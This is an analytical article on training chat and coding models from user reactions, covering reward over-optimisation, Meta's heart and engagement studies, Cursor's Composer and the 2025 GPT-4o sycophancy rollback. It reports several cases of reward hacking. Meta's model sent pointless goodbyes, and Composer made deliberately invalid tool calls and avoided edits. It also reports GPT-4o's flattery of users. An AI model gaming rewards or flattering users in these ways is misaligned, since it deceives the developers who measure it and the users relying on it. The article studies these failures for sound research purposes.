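A higher score always converts to a higher probability, so a developer who only wants the best of several responses can ignore the conversion. Average scores are less reliable. Two responses that score 5 and 95 per cent have the same average as two that both score 50, but the first pair would receive about eight times as many hearts in real use.

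### Testing the predictions

Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. Given one random response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10).

Conventional reward models train on two responses to the same prompt, so any difference in ratings must come from the responses. Hearts come from separate conversations, so a model might learn which prompts attract hearts instead of which responses do. To measure this effect, the team took a public Anthropic dataset of paired responses, deleted one response from each pair, and labelled the rest good or bad. A model trained on these separate labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This was an easier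 task than learning from hearts, because annotators had judged every response.

In a more demanding test, Han and colleagues checked whether the scores predict how users will react to a new chatbot. They took ten earlier versions of Meta's model and computed each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared these averages with changes in the rate of heart reactions during A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. They therefore recommend using the scores to screen new models before release, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that slower signals, such as whether users keep using the chatbot, are much harder to predict.

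None of the ten models had been trained to raise the P[Love] score. The correlation therefore shows that the score works as a measurement, but not whether it would still work for a model trained to raise it.

### Adding hearts to the reward

Han and colleagues then used P[Love] to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At each of roughly 10,000 steps, the model wrote four responses to each prompt in a batch and trained on the one with the highest reward, while a KL penalty limited how far it could move from its starting point. Three reward models scored the responses for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Each had its own set of prompts because the team found the safety and heart scores tended to conflict.

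The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline model, 0.1 for the "moderate" model and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. Meta then gave each model to a random group of users, who sent it at least 1 million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
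| Hearts per 100,000 responses | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate model and by 28 per cent with the aggressive one. The larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The P[Love] scores had risen by 18 and 33 per cent, so they correctly predicted an increase but overstated its size for both models. However, the scores and the hearts came from different sets of prompts.

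The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The responses were about as long as before but more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. This fits the earlier finding that P[Love] mainly measures tone.

Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for the smaller gain, 9.7 per cent, but their test overstates its certainty by treating every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to the models, and one user may send dozens of prompts and give hearts to many of the responses. This clustering makes the share of responses that receive hearts vary more between groups by chance. If it increased the variance by just 17 per cent, the smaller gain would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The 28 per cent gain is much more secure, because it would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as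 large.

### Goodbyes and other costs

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 per cent for the moderate model and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The reward model behind it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters. If response A scores $d$ points higher than response B, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

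$$\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The loss is real but smaller than "16 per cent" might suggest. The aggressive model's average is 0.25 below the baseline's. If the difference were the same for every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56 per cent of the time. Compared with the moderate model, they would prefer the baseline's response 52 per cent of the time.

The clearest sign of reward hacking was the aggressive model's overuse of the word "bye". In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because people give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. The aggressive model used the word almost four times as often as the baseline, sometimes where it made no sense. For example, when a user typed gibberish, the model replied with a goodbye, and it did so again after each further message. In another example,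 a high-scoring reply to a greeting said how nice the chat had been and wished the user a wonderful day.

Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from the moderate model and describe it as free of visible reward hacking. But its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions is another way of closing the conversation, because a question invites the user to continue.

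The word "bye" explains little of the 28 per cent gain in hearts. An extra 2.1 per cent of responses contained it, and if each was twice as likely as average to get a heart, that would raise the overall rate of hearts by about 2 per cent. The rest must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The rate of hearts doesn't measure whether users were better off with a warmer chatbot.

The team's main protection against such behaviour was adjusting the weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to reward predicted hearts only for responses that also score high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye is rewarded only where it is appropriate. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for Meta's companion characters, whose developers use predicted reactions to help rank sampled responses but no longer as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

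### Training on labels without a predictor

The main advantage of a predicted-rating model is that it can score responses no user has seen, but this also lets the policy find responses that the model overrates. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead train the policy directly on responses labelled good or bad, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular earlier method, also avoids a separate reward model, but it needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. KTO needs only one response and its label. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

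KTO first measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training:

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the average change across the policy's own responses. Training raises the value

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

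where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. A good response gains value when it becomes more likely than the reference point, and a bad one when it becomes less likely.

An example's effect on training is proportional to the slope of $\sigma$, which is greatest when $r$ equals $z_0$. With $\beta=0.1$, a response at that point has about 38 times as much influence as one with $r$ 50 points higher or lower. A response labeled "good" therefore has almost no effect in KTO if the policy has already made it far less likely. This helps if the label was a mistake, but hurts if the response was a difficult example that the model needed to learn from.

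KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train Mistral 7B on one labelled response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to the reference answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model did better with KTO than with DPO even after the researchers removed 90 per cent of the good examples and gave the remaining good ones more weight.

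These labels came from conventional preference data, in which the preferred response counted as good and the other as bad. Hearts would be much harder to use. A developer would have to count 999 of every 1,000 responses as bad and give each heart about a thousand times the weight. On average, this would favour responses that get more hearts than usual, much as P[Love] does. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) similarly describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression, which uses the same loss as P[Love]. But Ethayarajh and colleagues used batches of 32 examples. At that size, only about one batch in 30 would contain a heart, and the heart would dominate that batch's update. KTO is better suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down, where a bad label at least means that a user complained.

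When people disagree about a response, KTO's default settings favour the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this could make models neglect minority preferences, and that users' tastes might become more alike as they adapt to the models.

### Learning from the user's next message

A written complaint can identify what was wrong with a response, unlike a good-or-bad label. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without turning them into a score. A model can often correct its response after reading a complaint, and their method relies on this ability.

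In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The researchers then give the same model the original prompt together with the user's objection and compute how likely each token of the old response is now. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model originally gave to token $i$, and $p_i'$ is the token's probability with the objection in the prompt, the token's advantage is

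$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.05 once the user's objection is added to the model's context. Its advantage is about −2.5, so training makes the comma less likely in similar situations. "YES" remains likely, so training lowers its probability little or not at all. This is on-policy distillation with the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the user's next message. That message provides the new information, and the model's ability to understand it allows training to correct individual tokens.

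Most messages in real conversations contain no feedback, but these messages have little effect on training. If a user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the advantages stay close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset selected for user feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones. The scores below are percentages.

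| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and some disappear with random conversations, but a control experiment shows that they come from the users' messages. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses, which older OpenAI models had written, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Training it instead on the users' reactions to those responses raised the score to 46.1.

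Another approach is to have the model rewrite its response using the user's follow-up message, then train it to prefer the new version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found many suitable messages in WildChat. After the opening request, about 36 per cent of user messages were new attempts that contained some feedback, and under 2 per cent were praise. The 36 per cent figure is about twice the share of negative messages that Peng and colleagues found, mainly because Jin and colleagues also counted clarifications and refined prompts.

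Their results suggest that the users' feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. It preferred those of the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 32.5 per cent of cases, and training on rewrites guided by user feedback raised this to 52.0 per cent. But the same procedure still reached 46.3 per cent when the model wrote new responses without seeing the feedback. The team also used reward models to discard poor rewrites, and without this filtering the gain shrank to 2.5 points. Much of the outside information therefore came from the reward models, not the users.

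Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also report mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Using the content of users' feedback improved answers to short test questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

Feedback is harder to use when a single message contains several kinds. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from the kitchen and then request an unrelated poem. The correction applies to anyone who asks the same question, the analogy suits this user, and the request for a poem gives no information about the quality of the response. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model separate these parts. They train one set of added parameters to make the corrections default behaviour, and another to learn when an optional refinement would help. In the real conversations they used, Qwen3-8B classified only 19 per cent of the parts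 as necessary corrections, 43 per cent as optional refinements and 38 per cent as unusable.

On a test with simulated users, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues reached 49.6. Real feedback produced smaller improvements. Li and colleagues found a likely reason. The first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97 per cent of the simulated tasks but in only 50 per cent of the real ones. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain from real conversations.

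Reducing feedback to a number also discards useful distinctions. A redundant but correct answer and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to produce each response when given the prompt and the feedback it received. After training, they add the desired praise to the prompt, and the model writes a response likely to earn it. Mixed or negative feedback is useful too, because the model learns from it which responses lead to which comments.

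Developers of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, are applying similar ideas to the results of an agent's actions, such as error messages. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that updates personal agents during use, based on tool output and users' corrections and repeated questions. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) condenses what happened later in a task into feedback on each earlier step. The method matched or beat GRPO with one eighth as many practice runs. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) likewise has the model reassess a recorded action in light of its consequences.

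Updating a model during use also lets it adapt to one person. In a test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user preferred short, casual summaries. A judge model favoured the adapted model's summaries over the original's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the user's preference reversed, the model soon adapted to the new one. Someone who kept rewarding unsafe or misleading answers could change the model's behaviour in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell such a user from a well-meaning one.

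## When does raising a predicted rating stop helping?

Training a policy to raise a predicted rating gradually moves its responses away from those the predictor learned from, and some of the new responses get higher scores than they deserve. Eventually the predicted rating keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The repeated goodbyes in Meta's experiment with heart reactions are one example.

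### Two curves from 2022

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of responses at many stages of training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they raised the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

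They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

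The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero:

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At twice this distance, the gain is gone. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the safe distance and the best possible gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

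### How far does best-of-4 move a model?

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all score lower. Selection therefore makes a response $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

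$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=4$, this is $1.386-0.75=0.636$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so $d$ is about 0.80. No response becomes more than four times as likely. For $n=1{,}000$, the divergence is 5.91 nats and $d$ is 2.43, so taking 250 times as many samples only roughly triples the distance.

So choosing once among four responses changes a model little. But in the heart-reaction study, Meta trained on the best of four responses at each of about 10,000 steps, and each step started from the model the previous step had produced, so small changes could add up to a large one. The distances are not directly comparable, however, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement.

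### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. If $X$ is also normally distributed, a response whose proxy score is $s$ above average has a true score that is above average by

$$s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

on average. If the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. Progress is slower than it appears, but it never reverses.

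Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the proxy's failure on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to rate longer answers higher, and the policy keeps writing longer answers after extra length stops helping. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, so it did not solve the problem, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

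### Later tests

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. When they allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

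The safe distance also depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons increases the useful divergence by at most 0.69 nats, about as much as a single best-of-4 selection produces.

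In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

A more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares models that judge stories with and without writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model trained on Reddit votes. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, training against the judges that answered directly produced a policy with a higher peak gold rating. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 on the Elo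 scale used in chess, then fell to 501.

The two kinds of judge had also gone through different training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. A high gold rating also did not guarantee good writing. In one of the better runs, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. A different judge model chose the stories from the direct-answer runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is little better than chance.

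Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new judgements on the latest model's responses and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi repeated this four times with small models and simulated judges in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimisation decreased but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Combining the judgements from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Meta has used the same approach for longer, with real users.

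### Fifteen versions of a companion chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, covers 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Meta wanted to increase engagement but could measure it only after users had tried a new version, so it trained reward models to estimate which responses would be engaging.

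The main reward came from trained annotators, who read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible responses, then ranked the responses by how engaging they were. A 70-billion-parameter preference model learned to predict these rankings. Separate user-signal models, mostly with 8 billion parameters, estimated the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback.

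For each new version, the team collected recent conversations and annotations, retrained the reward models and sampled several responses to each prompt. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on the highest-scoring responses, used a little DPO for safety and style, and finished with reinforcement learning. They then compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually on 10 per cent of traffic each.

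The tests measured *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and *depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The table shows the percentage change in each, with approximate 95 per cent margins. It also shows the reward model's win rate, the share of prompts on which it rated the new version's response above the old one's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
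|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

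By Meta's own figures, six of the eight versions improved both measures. Meta counts seven in its summary, but breadth fell slightly with version 8. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 made statistically significant gains on both. Some of the improvement also didn't come from better text. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, as much as the version's entire gain.

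### What went wrong with version 12?

Version 12 showed the biggest improvement of any version in the reward model's scores on user prompts, but breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model scored the previous version higher. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and decided to keep future win rates below 65 per cent, ideally around 60.

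The case for exactly 65 per cent is weak. Version 11 exceeded it and still raised depth by 18.2 per cent. Version 14 reached 68.1 per cent after the team had adopted the limit, and it had the largest gain in breadth. *CharacterFlywheel* nevertheless states that versions 13 to 15 all kept to the limit, which it elsewhere gives as 70 per cent.

The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign in these data. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the others. But only one version failed, and its fall in depth was barely statistically significant, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.2 per cent.

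Reward models' accuracy on new annotations is better evidence that they become outdated. A model trained on annotations up to 18 November 2024 picked the preferred response in only 54.6 per cent of live-chat comparisons from the next batch, where guessing would give 50. Adding that batch to the training data raised the figure to 66.9 per cent. Fresh prompts also helped the policy. In an A/B test, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on prompts from older conversations.

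Some unwanted habits come from the prompts rather than the reward model. The team removed all emojis from the text before scoring, so the reward model could not favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy imitated earlier turns of the conversation. The team then started cleaning the prompts as well.

### Four biases in users' reactions

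The user-signal models were useful for measurement. In a small study, their predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up largely agreed with the main preference model about which versions were better. But the team judged the user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

Delayed feedback is one source of bias. Users often don't rate an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions, even when the question made a good answer possible. The way conversations end is another source, because many thumbs-up follow a closing message full of thanks, good wishes or flattery.

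The share of positive reactions also varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose both are equally common, and 80 per cent of the ratings for images are positive but only 40 per cent of those for role-play. A predictor that labels every image response good and every role-play response bad would be right 70 per cent of the time without having learned anything about quality. Finally, the predictors give too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. If the user was already delighted, the next response gets a high score almost regardless of its content.

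Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team now uses only the continuation and thumbs-up predictions, and only as extra scores for ranking sampled responses before fine-tuning. This is safer partly because ranking compares responses to the same prompt, so a bonus for the topic or the user's earlier mood is the same for all of them and does not affect their order. The bonus also cancels in GRPO's advantages, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify small differences that are mostly noise.

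Ranking limits the effect of the biases towards long answers and warm endings but does not remove them, since one candidate may be a question and another a farewell. Choosing the best of $k$ responses makes any given response at most $k$ times as likely in each round, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing in the same direction for thousands of steps.

### A new coding model every five hours

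Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses reactions more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do after receiving its output. The system collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, converts users' behaviour into rewards and updates the parameters. Cursor releases the new model if it passes a set of automatic tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the model being updated. This avoids much of the ageing that Meta saw in its reward models.

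In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or numbers of users, so it is hard to tell how certain the two smaller changes are.

Cursor's rewards come from actual behaviour instead of predictions, but its model, Composer, still found ways to exploit them. Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands, and the system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. An attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success then averages −0.4, so making an invalid call gives a better score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid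 calls as failures.

In the other hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits started to fall sharply, and the developers noticed and changed the reward. At Meta, predictors of user reactions had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. How developers count the turns that get no reaction can affect whether a model asks too many questions or too few.

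Discarding data can cause a similar problem. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train an agent for the retailer JD.com on purchases and on what customers write after a recommendation. They leave out cases in which the customer changes the subject or gives up, because these cases provide little information about the recommendation's quality. People leave for many reasons, so this is reasonable for any single case. But if a new version drove more customers away, the next round of training would mostly leave them out.

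### Do real users make hacks easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get their work done and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must by definition lead to a better model. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want.

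Their own examples do not support the argument well. In both hacks, the reward did not reflect that a response was useless to the user. The developers found the problem with questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, which they could also have done in a simulation. Users did not expose the hack in the heart-reaction study either, since they gave 28 per cent more hearts to the model that overused "bye".

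Training with real users does have one clear advantage, which is that hacks that depend on flaws in a simulation cannot work. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that earn more reward there. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks such as rebuilding features that another agent had deleted from a program. But the company has not published a comparison of how often hacks occur, or how soon developers catch them, in simulated training and in training with real users.

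Version 12 of Meta's chatbot is better evidence that testing with real users can reveal a problem. The reward model rated the new version higher than the old one, but an A/B test showed that people used it less. The test could reveal this because it measured usage rather than reward. When a model is evaluated by the same measure it is trained to maximize, a hack that raises its reward also raises its evaluation score.

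### What engagement measures leave out

Even a separate A/B test can detect only the harms it measures. Breadth and depth measure how often and how much people use a chatbot, but not whether they are glad afterwards that they did. Someone may talk to a character for longer because it is good company, it keeps misunderstanding them, or they find it hard to stop. *CharacterFlywheel* lists well-being among the purposes of these conversations but reports no measure of it.

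The annotators also ranked responses by how engaging they were, so their rankings are not an independent check on this. The team tracked other qualities, and some improved. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. But the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 70.0 per cent in version 8 to 55.8 per cent in version 14. Users who come for companionship would hardly notice that drop, so it would have little effect on an engagement metric.

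Depth can also mislead because it leaves out everyone who did not use the characters during the test. It rises if a new version drives away people who chat only briefly, even if nobody who remains chats more, and falls if the version attracts many casual users, even if nobody cuts back. Depth therefore needs to be read together with breadth. Breadth hardly changed with version 12, so a shift in the number of users is unlikely to explain the fall in depth.

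Slow effects are the hardest to measure. A seven-day test cannot show whether people tire of a chatbot after a month or come to depend on it. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, long before many bugs or security flaws are found, so an edit that stays in the code counts in the model's favour even if it has a flaw nobody has noticed yet. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

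## Does training on user approval teach flattery and manipulation?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users so heavily. Part of the update's training had rewarded responses for getting a thumbs-up. This is the best-known case of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this case alone isn't enough to establish that training on approval teaches flattery. Other evidence comes from studies of which answers people prefer and from experiments that train models on the ratings of simulated users.

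### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. After supervised fine-tuning, it uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

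The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *The New York Times*, said these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions.

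OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned praise. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version.

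The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

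### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI states as fact that it added a ratings reward and that its tests failed, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a firmer explanation, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's two posts reports training the same model with and without the ratings reward, an experiment that could settle the matter.

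The explanation is plausible, because adding a reward can change which response scores highest even if the existing rewards stay the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on the ratings reward. If ratings have 10 per cent of the weight and the primary reward has the rest, the honest reply scores higher by $0.9-0.3=0.6$ points. If ratings have 30 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher by $0.9-0.7=0.2$ points.

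However, the new reward cannot explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included the late March version that OpenAI went back to, which came out before the update that introduced the reward. Ratings may still have influenced the March version in some other way, since OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of shaping the model's behaviour.

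Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 14 models. They sent each model 3,298 messages that invited it to agree with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and more explicit than many real memories would be. But the test involved no training, so a model's memory can increase sycophancy whatever reward its developers use.

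### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

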